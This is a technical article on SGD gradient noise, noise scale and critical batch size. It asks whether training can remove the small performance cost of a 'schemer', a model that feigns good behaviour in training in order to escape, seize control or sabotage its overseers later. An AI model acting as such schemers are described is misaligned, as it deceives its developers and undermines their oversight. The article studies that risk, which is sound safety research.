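# Gradient noise and the smallest loss differences stochastic gradient descent can resolve

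## The question, and what it means for training to resolve a loss difference

Developers train nearly all neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant such as Adam. SGD changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps, each based on a random sample of the training data. The direction of the steps varies with the sample, so some of the movement is progress toward a better network and some is random. When two possible networks are nearly equally good, the random movement can overwhelm the progress toward the better one.

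Two language models might behave almost identically, except that one uses a little of its computation on reasoning that doesn't help with the task, and so does the task very slightly worse. Whether training produces the better model depends on how much worse the other one does and how noisy the training steps are. It also depends, less obviously, on whether some series of small changes to the weights leads from the worse model to the better one.

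The wasteful model that AI safety researchers have in mind is the "schemer", which Carlsmith (2023) defines in *Scheming AIs* as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, typically for goals its developers did not intend. Carlsmith put the chance that ordinary training methods would turn a sufficiently capable, goal-directed model into a schemer at about 25 percent. One reason for comfort, in Carlsmith's view, is that a schemer's extra reasoning might lower its performance, which training would select against.

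### Loss, gradients and noise

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and raising the probability to 0.5005 lowers the loss by 0.001 nats. The loss gap between two models, written Δ, is the difference between their expected losses over the distribution that the training data come from. Because Δ is an average, differences in loss on rare tokens add little to it. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats higher than the other's on one token in a thousand, and the same elsewhere, Δ is only 0.0001 nats.

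In reinforcement learning, where a model takes actions and receives a score, reward takes the place of loss, and higher is better. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for whatever signal the training process turns into weight changes, so the argument about schemers covers both settings.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. SGD estimates it from a minibatch, a random handful of training examples, and moves the weights the other way:

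new weights = old weights − η × (true gradient + error)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) write the rule in this form, with an error that averages zero. This error is the gradient noise. Averaging over a batch of B independent examples divides its variance by B, but no finite batch drawn from varied data removes it.

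### The schemer's speed cost

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) illustrates the extra reasoning with a model that wants gold coins. Before starting the task, the model has to work out that doing what its developers want now will get it more coins later. A model that already wants what its developers want can skip this step. Hubinger argues that the step takes more computation but doesn't make the model more complex, because the model derives the conclusion as it runs and doesn't need to store it in its weights.

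Carlsmith adds that a schemer must not only decide to play along but also keep checking whether the moment has come to escape or seize control, which could be hard work if its overseers are setting traps. It may also sabotage its overseers in the meantime and hide the evidence, which takes even more work but is optional. The speed cost is the performance lost to all this work. A model that simply wants reward mostly avoids it, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives the lack of unnecessary instrumental reasoning (reasoning about means to some further end) as one reason to think such models are plausible.

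Carlsmith guessed that a schemer loses more from being slower than it gains from having a simpler goal, but also thought that differences this modest "could easily be in the noise relative to other factors", such as how early the developers stop training. How much such differences matter depends on what Carlsmith's section *On “slack” in training* calls slack, the degree to which training tolerates a model that gets less reward than it could. A low-slack process is like a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits. Carlsmith guessed that pretraining (learning to predict text) has less slack than later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and that longer training on more data might reduce slack.

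Carlsmith had no precise definition of slack. We can define it partially as the smallest loss gap Δ at which training still reliably finds the better solution. This definition separates slack from a different problem, training data that don't distinguish between two goals at all. If every gold object in the training environments is a coin, a model that pursues gold things gets exactly the same reward as one that pursues gold coins. Δ is then zero, and no amount of training pressure will favor one model over the other.

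### Three senses of "resolve"

Training can resolve a loss difference in three senses. It resolves the difference by drift if the average gradient moves the weights toward the better solution faster than noise scatters them, by outcome if training ends at the better solution more often than at the worse one, and by measurement if an observer who compares final losses can see the difference. These senses are easy to confuse, but a toy case is enough to show that they differ.

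Suppose a network has a single weight that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with steep walls in the loss at both ends. Solution A is at 0 and solution B is at 1. The loss falls at a constant rate from A to B, by a total of Δ = 0.001 nats, so the slope has magnitude 0.001 everywhere between them. Each minibatch gradient equals the slope plus a random error with standard deviation s = 0.1, a hundred times the slope's magnitude. Training starts at A and runs for 200,000 steps.

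In n steps, the slope moves the weight by ηnΔ, while noise alone would spread it over about ηs√n. Crossing the line therefore takes 1/(ηΔ) steps from the slope alone, or about 1/(ηs)² steps from noise alone.

| Learning rate η | Steps for the slope to cross | Steps for noise to cross | Chance of ending in B's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | about 53% |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |
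| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | practically zero |

At a learning rate of 0.01 everything goes as one would hope. At 0.001 the slope beats the noise by a wider margin still, and yet the run ends about a fifth of the way along, on A's side. Training has resolved the gap by drift and then stopped before the drift could decide the outcome. With a learning rate of 1 the trouble is the reverse. Noise throws the weight from end to end ten times faster than the slope can carry it, but B still comes out slightly ahead, and anyone who repeated the run a couple of thousand times would notice. (The 53 percent follows from the weight's long-run distribution, whose density rises toward B as exp(Δw/T), where w is the weight's position and T = ηs²/2 is the effective temperature.)

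An observer with one finished copy of A and one of B can detect a loss difference that training barely resolves, by running both on the same million tokens of fresh text. Suppose the difference between their losses varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.0001 nats, so a gap of 0.001 nats is easy to detect, even if training at the highest learning rate is almost equally likely to end at A or B.

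Suppose instead that the observer has only the final losses of separate training runs, and that these vary by 0.01 nats for reasons unrelated to A and B, such as the random starting weights. The observer would need about 800 runs of each kind for the difference between the averages to reach two standard errors, even though SGD might have followed the slope toward the lower loss in every run. A researcher who finds no gap between a few runs has therefore learned little about whether SGD can act on the loss difference.

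The toy case also favors the better solution because its noise is the same everywhere and its two ends are equally wide. Azizian and colleagues proved that, in general, the region SGD visits most in the long run minimizes an "energy" that depends on the noise as well as the loss, and this region need not contain the lowest loss. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) works out a simpler case, with equal noise in all directions and exponentially long training. In that case, the odds between two minima depend on their widths as well as on the loss gap divided by a temperature, so SGD can favor a wider minimum even if its loss is slightly higher.

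### A cost in performance and a bias toward speed

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "training selects for speed." In the first, speed matters only because it contributes to reward. Slow reasoning wastes resources, which makes the model perform worse, and SGD selects against worse performance. In the second, SGD favors speed even between models that perform equally well. Speed is then part of SGD's inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning process to one solution over another apart from the data.

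Carlsmith reports that Hubinger regards these as two views of the same question. Carlsmith was not convinced, and gives the analogy of a house buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has some other, poorly understood tastes. Carlsmith would look at the price to predict which house the buyer will choose.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, so it is exactly zero in any direction where a small change to the weights shortens a computation but leaves every output the same. Shortening a computation also doesn't by itself make a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, run faster, because every token passes through all the layers whatever those layers are doing. Hubinger accordingly describes speed in machine learning as traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias", meaning that the size of the model limits how long it can compute, but there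 is no penalty for computing longer within that limit. A schemer's extra reasoning therefore hurts performance only if it takes up capacity that would otherwise have gone to something useful, and it may not hurt performance at all in a network with spare capacity.

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith suggests that speed costs could matter more early in training than at the end, because capacity might be scarcer when few of the weights do anything useful yet. Speed costs could also matter more in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, if developers penalize length, because the extra reasoning then lowers reward directly.

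One reader made much the same point in the comments under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), arguing that slowness can count against a pattern of thought only by lowering reward. Someone replied that this is true of length penalties, but that some forms of speed preference do not act through reward. They gave the cap on a transformer's depth as one example, and added that SGD might have some bias toward shorter chains of computation because of details of how it works. This is possible, because a computation that needs only half the layers can sit at several depths in a network, so more settings of the weights may implement it. But such a bias would depend on the number of these settings and on the initial weights, and measuring Δ would not show how strong it is. It therefore does not support the argument that a schemer loses because it performs worse.

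### Where the gradient has something to act on

Even a real difference in performance between two models is not enough to make SGD replace the worse one with the better one. SGD makes small changes that each follow the local slope, and as Carlsmith puts it, it cannot "hop" to a better model elsewhere. Carlsmith raises this mainly as an obstacle to SGD turning an honest model into a schemer, but it applies equally to turning a schemer into an honest model.

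The gold-coin schemer behaves well in training because of the same reasoning that slows it down. If that reasoning weakens a little, the model may do the task slightly worse, and the gradient then pushes to restore it. For the gradient to remove the scheming, there would have to be a path through weight space along which the loss keeps falling while a direct disposition to do the task grows and the reasoning about gold coins fades. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that such paths exist, since a network's weights can move in a great many directions, and describes a schemer that training has "relentlessly ground down" into a model that seeks reward directly. But Carlsmith also thinks that most discussion of schemers assumes that a schemer which arises early enough locks itself in.

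There is some reason to expect at least local pressure against wasted thought. Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), agreed with the optimists that gradient-based training probably makes it harder than evolution does for a system to retain thoughts that don't directly help it earn reward. But the deliberation may be easier to remove than the goal. Carlsmith notes that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Training might then discard the goal that produced the conclusion, which would be good news. Or the goal might remain but require almost no computation. On Hubinger's account, once a model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal, differences in performance no longer push gradient descent to change that goal. A schemer that had cut most of the computation its scheming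 needs would be close to that position, with a much smaller Δ than it started with.

If every route from the schemer to the better model first raises the loss, a barrier separates the two, and the average gradient near the schemer pushes the weights back toward it. A larger Δ does not help unless it also lowers the barrier. Without a change in the training data or the objective, only noise can carry the weights across.

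## Gradient noise scale and critical batch size

The toy case in the previous section fixed the slope and the noise in advance. In a real network, nobody knows the slope toward a slightly better solution, but the overall noise in the gradient is easy to measure. The usual measure is the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which the noise is as large as the true gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* to predict, without trying every batch size, when larger batches stop producing better steps. Beyond that point, splitting a larger batch over more processors no longer shortens training.

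### The best step from a noisy gradient

The weights are θ, the loss over the whole data distribution is L(θ), and the true gradient at θ is G. A batch of B independent examples gives an estimate g, which equals G on average and has covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. Σ describes how much each component varies from example to example and which components vary together. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures the curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the weights move.

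One SGD step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg. To second order in the step length, the new loss is

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η Gᵀg + ½ η² gᵀHg

Now average over all the batches that SGD might have drawn. In the middle term the errors cancel, leaving |G|², the squared length of the true gradient. In the last term they don't cancel, because g appears twice, so the expected loss is

L(θ) − η|G|² + ½ η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

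The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) adds up the noise in every direction, weighted by the curvature there. A longer step makes more progress through the term −η|G|² but pays for it through the term in η², and noise adds to that price. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best step length and the progress it brings:

best η = η_max / (1 + N/B), where η_max = |G|² / (GᵀHG)

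expected fall in loss = (largest possible fall) / (1 + N/B)

N = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

A step on a batch of N examples, where N is the gradient noise scale, makes half as much progress as a step on an infinitely large batch. When the batch is much smaller than N, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step, but when it is much larger, doubling it mostly wastes computation.

Computing H for a large network is expensive, so researchers usually assume that the curvature is the same in every direction. H then cancels, leaving the simplified noise scale:

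N_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that this argument assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction. Language-model developers mostly use Adam, which rescales each component of the gradient. Unequal curvature can also matter a great deal. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, and single-example gradients have a variance of 1 in each direction. One direction has curvature 100, and training has nearly settled there, so the slope is only 0.01. The other has curvature 1 and a slope of 0.1. N_simple is then about 200 examples, but N is about 5,000, because most of the noise that raises the loss is in the sharp direction, while most of the gradient is in the other.

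### Measuring it from two batch sizes

The squared length of a batch gradient is, on average, too large, because noise adds to it:

average of |g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

Two batch sizes give two equations, which are enough to solve for |G|² and tr(Σ). When several processors share a batch, the measurement takes almost no extra computation. Each processor already computes the gradient of its own share, which is a small-batch gradient, and the training program averages these into a large-batch gradient at every step.

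Suppose eight processors each handle 50,000 tokens. The squared length of the gradient averages 0.21 on a single processor and 0.035 after averaging over all eight, that is, over 400,000 tokens. Then

|G|² = (400,000 × 0.035 − 50,000 × 0.21) / 350,000 = 0.01

tr(Σ) = (0.21 − 0.035) / (1/50,000 − 1/400,000) = 10,000

and N_simple is 10,000 / 0.01, or one million tokens. If the simplification holds, each 400,000-token step makes 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 29 percent, of the progress that a noiseless step would make. In practice the estimate of |G|² is itself noisy, since it is a small difference between large numbers, and McCandlish and colleagues therefore averaged both quantities over many steps before dividing.

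### From noise scale to critical batch size

If each step makes 1/(1 + N/B) of the noiseless progress, then matching one noiseless step takes 1 + N/B steps and uses B + N examples. Over a whole run with constant N, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss are

S = S_min (1 + N/B) and E = E_min (1 + B/N)

Small batches save data and large ones save steps. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, the point at which a run needs twice the minimum of both. In the theory it equals N, but it can be measured without any reference to gradients, by training at many batch sizes and fitting the curve. They did so on a range of tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. A selection of their results, over whole runs, shows how well the prediction did:

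| Task | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying digits (MNIST), images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet), images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing and reconstructing house-number images, images | 40 | 2 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word), tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Playing Dota one against one, frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale predicts the critical batch size to about the right order of magnitude across very different tasks, though it is wrong by a factor of ten or twenty on some of them. That is accurate enough for choosing how many processors to rent, but it is weak support for a claim about a loss difference of a thousandth of a nat.

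The noise scale for a given task also changes during training. For the text model, it began near 1,000 tokens and averaged 150,000 over the run, as expected if the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same. The noise may also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in language models of up to a billion parameters increases with distance from the initial weights, though its measurements used random displacements of the weights rather than an actual training run.

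The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size sixteenfold partway through a run, the noise scale rose about sixteenfold, and it fell back when they restored the old settings. With a high learning rate, the weights bounce around higher on the valley walls, where the true gradient is larger, which lowers the noise scale. A reported noise scale therefore means little unless the learning rate was well tuned.

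### Tests on recent language models

OpenAI's GPT-3 report mentions the noise scale, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that it was a reliable guide to batch size and measured the critical batch size directly. They took checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and continued training from each with several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They compared losses after 2 billion tokens and defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 nats above that of any smaller one.

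By this measure, the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and levels off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models look alike. The simplified noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend.

They then trained a 1B model with a batch of 1,024 documents, doubling it after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. It finished with a slightly lower loss than a model that kept the small batch throughout (2.543 against 2.549 nats) and took 43 percent fewer steps. So the measurements were useful for choosing batch sizes in practice. But the tolerance of 0.01 nats, which they call arbitrary, is generous. Late in a run of hundreds of billions of tokens, training on another 2 billion lowers the loss very little, so a batch size that wasted many of those tokens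 might still keep the loss within the tolerance.

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found a much smaller discrepancy between the noise scale and the critical batch size. Their dataset covers 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators, with 11 million to a billion parameters. The noise scale overestimated the critical batch size for the classifiers and underestimated it for the language models and image generators, but not by orders of magnitude. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at equal loss, and larger models ended with higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. The language models' noise scales went up to about a million tokens.

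Part of the disagreement with Merrill and colleagues is over the definition of critical batch size. Aach and colleagues define it by the extra data a run needs, and count a batch as too large once that reaches 20 percent. They suggest that the OLMo test comes closer to finding the largest batch from which training can still recover, regardless of how much data is wasted.

With a 20 percent threshold, the formula E = E_min (1 + B/N) puts the critical batch size at a fifth of the noise scale. The noise scale should therefore exceed the critical batch size for classifiers, and most of the gap closed when they allowed 50 percent more data. For language models, they used a 10 percent threshold, where the formula gives a tenth of the noise scale, but the measured critical batch size was larger than the noise scale itself. The simplified formula was therefore off by a factor of about ten or more.

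Aach and colleagues favor unequal curvature as the explanation. Language has a few very common tokens and many rare ones, which is known to make curvature unequal. But all their runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and they measured the gradients before AdamW rescaled them, so both assumptions may be at fault. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), an engineering report on training OLMo models, treats the simplified noise scale as a useful intuition and not as an exact estimator, which seems about right.

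### More data, larger batches

How large can batches be in a long run? Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. With the amount of data fixed, larger models had almost the same critical batch size. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, the critical batch size in tokens, again at 20 percent extra data, grew with the number of training tokens D as

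critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × D^0.47

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used a different model design, dataset and learning-rate schedule, and found an exponent of 0.46 from their smaller runs and about 0.5 from all their runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the formula to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens. For a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 10 million tokens per batch, though it was fitted to runs with far fewer tokens.

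Below the critical batch size, training progress depends on the total amount of data and hardly at all on how that data is divided into batches. If the critical batch size is defined as the size at which training needs twice the minimum data, the formula for E implies that a run at a tenth of that size needs 10 percent more data than the minimum. Shrinking the batch another tenfold saves only about 8 percent of the data but takes about nine times as many steps.

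In two studies, final loss changed little with batch size until batches became large, as the simple theory predicts. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, after training on 10.4 billion tokens, the best losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens differed by no more than 0.001 nats. At 2 million tokens, the difference was still within 0.004. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model with well-tuned weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). Its loss stayed between 2.563 and 2.570 for batches of 126 to 504 sequences, then rose to 2.637 at 2,016. The loss was also slightly higher with only 63 sequences, at 2.579, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

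Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the flatness in a solvable case, linear regression by SGD with a constant learning rate and averaged weights. If the learning rate is low enough for stability, the expected loss for a given amount of data depends, up to constant factors, only on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. In their analysis, SGD has had time to learn a direction if its curvature is at least B/(Dη), where B is the batch size, D is the amount of data and η is the learning rate. This threshold is the reciprocal of the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so with more data SGD can learn flatter directions even at the same batch size and learning rate.

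### Weak components of the gradient

None of these numbers is the smallest loss gap that training can resolve. N_simple compares the total noise with the total gradient. If large, easy improvements remain, they make up nearly all of |G|², and a small improvement adds almost nothing to it. McCandlish and colleagues warned in 2018 that "different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales", and a component that leads toward a slightly better solution could have a much higher noise scale than the whole gradient.

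Suppose the loss falls steadily by Δ as the weights move a distance d along some direction, and single-token gradients in that direction have variance σ². The slope is Δ/d, so the noise scale for this direction alone is

σ²d² / Δ²

Halving the loss gap along a direction quadruples that direction's noise scale. In the example with eight processors, the whole gradient had a noise scale of a million tokens. A direction with d = 1, σ² = 0.01 (a millionth of the total variance) and a loss gap of 0.00001 nats has a noise scale of 100 million tokens. In a batch of a million tokens, the error in this direction is typically ten times the slope. The direction contributes only one part in 100 million to |G|², and removing it would not noticeably change N_simple.

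The critical batch size is no better as a guide to weak components, because a few sharp directions seem to affect it strongly. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports an experiment in which raising the batch size sixteenfold partway through training a language model left the loss higher than in a run that kept the old batch size. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001 percent of directions removed up to 59.5 percent of the difference over the next 8 percent of training, while doing the same in equally many random directions barely helped. A large batch's overall performance thus depends partly on a tiny fraction of the directions in weight space, and nobody has shown that the path from a schemer to a non-schemer lies among them.

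A flat curve of loss against batch size does not show that the runs learned the same things. Two runs whose losses agree to within 0.001 nats could differ in whether they learned something that lowers the loss by 0.0001 nats, and comparing their losses would not reveal it.

SGD can still respond to a component whose noise scale is far above the batch size. In the toy case of the previous section, the noise scale was 10,000 times the batch size, yet training at the middle learning rate almost always ended on the better side, because the slope pushed the same way at every step while the errors largely cancelled.

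## How weak, consistent gradients add up over training

The cumulative effect of a constant gradient grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while the sum of the random errors grows only with the square root of that number. The weakest gradient that can outweigh the noise depends mainly on how many examples training uses.

### One flat direction

Take a single direction in weight space along which the loss is a straight slope, with gradient g everywhere and no curvature. Single-example gradients scatter around g with standard deviation σ, so the average over a batch of B examples has standard deviation σ/√B. After n steps at learning rate η,

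movement from the slope = ηng

typical movement from noise = ησ√(n/B)

ratio of the two = g√(nB)/σ = g√N/σ

where N = nB is the total number of examples. The slope outweighs the noise when

g > σ/√N

The learning rate cancels out, and the batch size affects the ratio only through N. Smaller batches give noisier gradients but allow more steps on the same data. At a ratio of 1, the weight ends up downhill of its starting point about 84 percent of the time, and at a ratio of 3, about 99.9 percent.

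With 10¹³ tokens, a realistic figure for a large pretraining run, the slope needs to exceed only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ σ to move the weight farther than noise does, if each token counts as an independent example. The previous section's noise scale for a single direction is σ²/g², so a slope meets this condition when the run has more tokens than its noise scale. In the direction with a noise scale of 100 million tokens, noise outweighs the slope in a batch of a million, but over 10¹³ tokens the slope moves the weight about 300 times as far as noise does.

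### Travel time

The weight also has to arrive. If the loss falls by Δ over a distance ℓ, the slope is Δ/ℓ and each step covers ηΔ/ℓ on average, so the whole trip takes

ℓ²/(ηΔ) steps

A standard guarantee for gradient descent has nearly the same form. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, noiseless descent with a small enough learning rate η brings the loss within ℓ²/(2ηt) of its minimum after t steps, where ℓ is the distance from the initial parameters to the minimizer. Bringing the loss within Δ of its minimum therefore takes at most ℓ²/(2ηΔ) steps.

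Travel time can be a much stricter condition than noise. Suppose a run takes a million steps, with 10¹³ tokens divided into batches of 10⁷, and that η = 0.1, ℓ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The slope outweighs the noise once Δ reaches about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats, but the weight covers the full distance only if Δ is at least 10⁻⁵ nats. With a loss gap of 10⁻⁶ nats, the weight would move a tenth of the way, and noise would shift its final position by only about 0.003.

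Using more data in larger batches doesn't help here, because only the number of steps matters. A higher learning rate helps but adds noise elsewhere, and Adam changes the length of the steps. Distance matters most, since a solution half as far away takes a quarter of the time to reach at the same Δ.

### The limit set by the data

Even a perfect learner can't choose between two models if the data don't reveal which is better. Suppose the difference between their losses varies from token to token with standard deviation s. Over N tokens the average difference has a standard error of s/√N, so telling the models apart at z standard errors takes

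N = (zs/Δ)² tokens

With s = 0.01 nats, Δ = 10⁻⁶ nats and z = 3, this is 9 × 10⁸ tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10¹³-token run. Data is therefore rarely the bottleneck in pretraining. It is more likely to be the bottleneck in fine-tuning, where the same calculation for 10⁸ tokens gives a smallest detectable gap of 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

The calculation depends on comparing both models on the same tokens, a practice that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for model evaluations. Losses vary far more from token to token than the difference between the two models' losses on the same token. If the losses had a standard deviation of 3 nats and the models were evaluated on different text, the comparison would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens per model.

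SGD automatically benefits from the paired comparison, because a token's gradient measures how its own loss would change if the weights moved. On a straight path where each token's gradient stays constant, s equals σℓ, and the condition for the slope to outweigh noise by a factor of z becomes exactly N > (zs/Δ)². In this ideal case, SGD uses the data as efficiently as an observer who compares the two finished models. SGD can still fail if the travel time is too long or if training departs from the ideal case in any of several ways.

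The amount of training data can limit what a model learns when the structure to be learned is faint enough. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) studies artificial languages in which the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. Sampling noise in the measured correlations shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training examples, so in a small training set the noise drowns out the long-range correlations, and a model can use only the nearer part of its context.

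### Correlated tokens

Neighboring tokens are not independent examples. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) includes an extreme case, in which each training sequence is one symbol repeated. With four sequences per symbol, lengthening the sequences raised the number of predictions per symbol from 4 to 256, but the training paths agreed to numerical precision because the extra predictions carried no new information.

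Real text lies somewhere in between. *LESS* (2024), a paper on selecting fine-tuning data, found that longer completions have smaller average gradients, as one would expect if the errors of individual tokens partly cancel. But according to the paper, the errors probably don't cancel as independent errors would, because tokens in one context are related in meaning.

The usual correction for clustered samples divides N by 1 + (L − 1)ρ, where L is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the average correlation between their gradients in the direction of interest. For documents of 1,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.01 raises the weakest usable slope about threefold. If every token in a document had the same gradient in that direction, the slope would rise 32-fold, and the 9 × 10⁸ tokens above would become 9 × 10¹¹, which is still less than a tenth of the run. The weakest usable slope still falls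 with the square root of N, and correlation changes only the constant. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) similarly concludes that dependence between tokens reduces the effective sample size but doesn't change the exponent that describes how loss falls with data.

### Curvature that erases old updates

On a curved loss, the effect of each update fades as training continues. With learning rate η and curvature λ, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so after m steps only a fraction (1 − ηλ)^m of an update's effect remains. Most of the effect is gone after about 1/(ηλ) steps.

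A weak slope g added to such a valley moves the bottom by g/λ, while noise scatters the weight around the bottom with a standard deviation of about σ√(η/(2λB)). The slope outweighs the noise when

g > σ / √(2B/(ηλ))

In a valley, the threshold depends on roughly the number of examples seen within the valley's memory, rather than the number in the whole run. With η = 0.1, batches of 10⁷ tokens and a curvature of 0.1, the memory is 100 steps long and the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ σ, seventy times higher than in a flat direction. Training for longer at the same learning rate doesn't lower the threshold. A direction counts as flat over n steps only if its curvature is below about 1/(ηn), which is 10⁻⁵ for a million steps at this learning rate.

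Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, tested this account on small language models. They started 50 SGD runs from the same point in a model of 6.6 million parameters and measured how far the runs spread apart along the 20 sharpest directions. The spread stopped growing at a level proportional to the learning rate and nearly independent of the curvature. In an even smaller model, where they could compute the full matrix of curvatures, the runs kept spreading apart along the nearly flat directions for as long as they were measured.

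Ignashin and colleagues also found that gradient variance in a direction was roughly proportional to its curvature, plus a small constant. Flat directions therefore have little gradient noise, and they also retain past updates. Since the threshold is a multiple of σ, a weaker slope is enough to reach it in these directions. But the researchers checked flat directions only in the smallest model, and they treat the link between noise and curvature as an empirical pattern without a general proof.

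### A slope that changes as the model changes

A weak gradient's contributions add up only while they point in the same direction. If the direction that lowers the loss changed at random every N₀ examples, the contributions from different periods would combine like noise, and the threshold would be σ/√N₀ however long training lasted.

The slope can also start out weak and grow. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved how many examples SGD needs in such cases to find one hidden direction in d dimensions, using each example once. A random starting point overlaps with the hidden direction by only about 1/√d. The slope depends on this overlap, m, through an "information exponent" k, and is proportional to m^(k−1) when m is near zero.

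If k is 1, the slope is there from the start and SGD needs a number of examples proportional to d. For k = 2, it needs more by roughly a logarithmic factor. For k of 3 or more, it needs about d^(k−1) examples, again up to logarithmic factors. With a million dimensions, going from k = 1 to k = 3 raises the requirement from on the order of a million examples to on the order of a trillion. Whenever k is at least 2, SGD uses almost all the data in the initial search and finishes quickly once it has a noticeable overlap.

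These theorems cover a narrow class of problems, but the difficulty they describe could easily arise on a path away from scheming. Suppose a direct disposition to do the task helps only once it is strong enough to take over from the reasoning about gold coins. The slope at the start would then be much smaller than Δ/ℓ, and a calculation from the total loss gap would make the transition look much easier than it is.

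### Noise and the path of single-pass training

Noise might also alter the slope indirectly, by carrying the weights into a different region of the loss. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in training that uses each example once, as most pretraining does. They proposed that SGD noisily follows the "golden path", their name for the path that noiseless gradient descent would take. For a quadratic loss with the same noise everywhere, they proved that the average of many SGD runs follows this path exactly, though noise still raises the expected loss.

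To test the idea on real networks, they trained some models with small batches, switched them to large batches partway through, and compared them with models trained on large batches from the start. They trained one of these, the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2-small, on web text with 64 sequences per batch, then switched to 512 after 2,880 steps while keeping the learning rate fixed. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the large-batch run's curve, shifted to the right. An image classifier (ResNet-18) trained on five million synthetic images behaved the same way, but without the shift. When they switched from large batches to small ones, the loss rose immediately and then followed the noisier small-batch curve.

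The rightward shift means the noisy language model had fallen behind by some number of steps. When the loss is quadratic, noise doesn't delay the average weights, so the delay comes either from scatter in the weights that takes a long time to settle or from the ways a network's loss isn't quadratic.

Models with equal losses could still behave differently, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible answer. After the switch, a formerly noisy model differed from a low-noise model at the same loss about as much as two low-noise models with different random seeds differed from each other. This is good evidence that noise does not lead training to a very different model, but much weaker evidence about small differences. Models trained with different seeds already differ a good deal, and a loss gap of 10⁻⁵ nats would be too small to see on their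 loss curves.

The golden path has known exceptions. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about 100 million tokens, small-batch runs eventually reached a lower loss on fresh text than large-batch runs. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* found a contrast between its language-model and image experiments that fits the same division between fresh and repeated data. In toy problems, noise can also push SGD out of a sharp minimum. Even when two models' outputs match, their weights may not, because reordering a network's units doesn't change what it computes. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that simplified networks learn the same features in the same order with and without noise, but it lists the conditions for a golden path as an open question.

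### Signals in a fraction of the data

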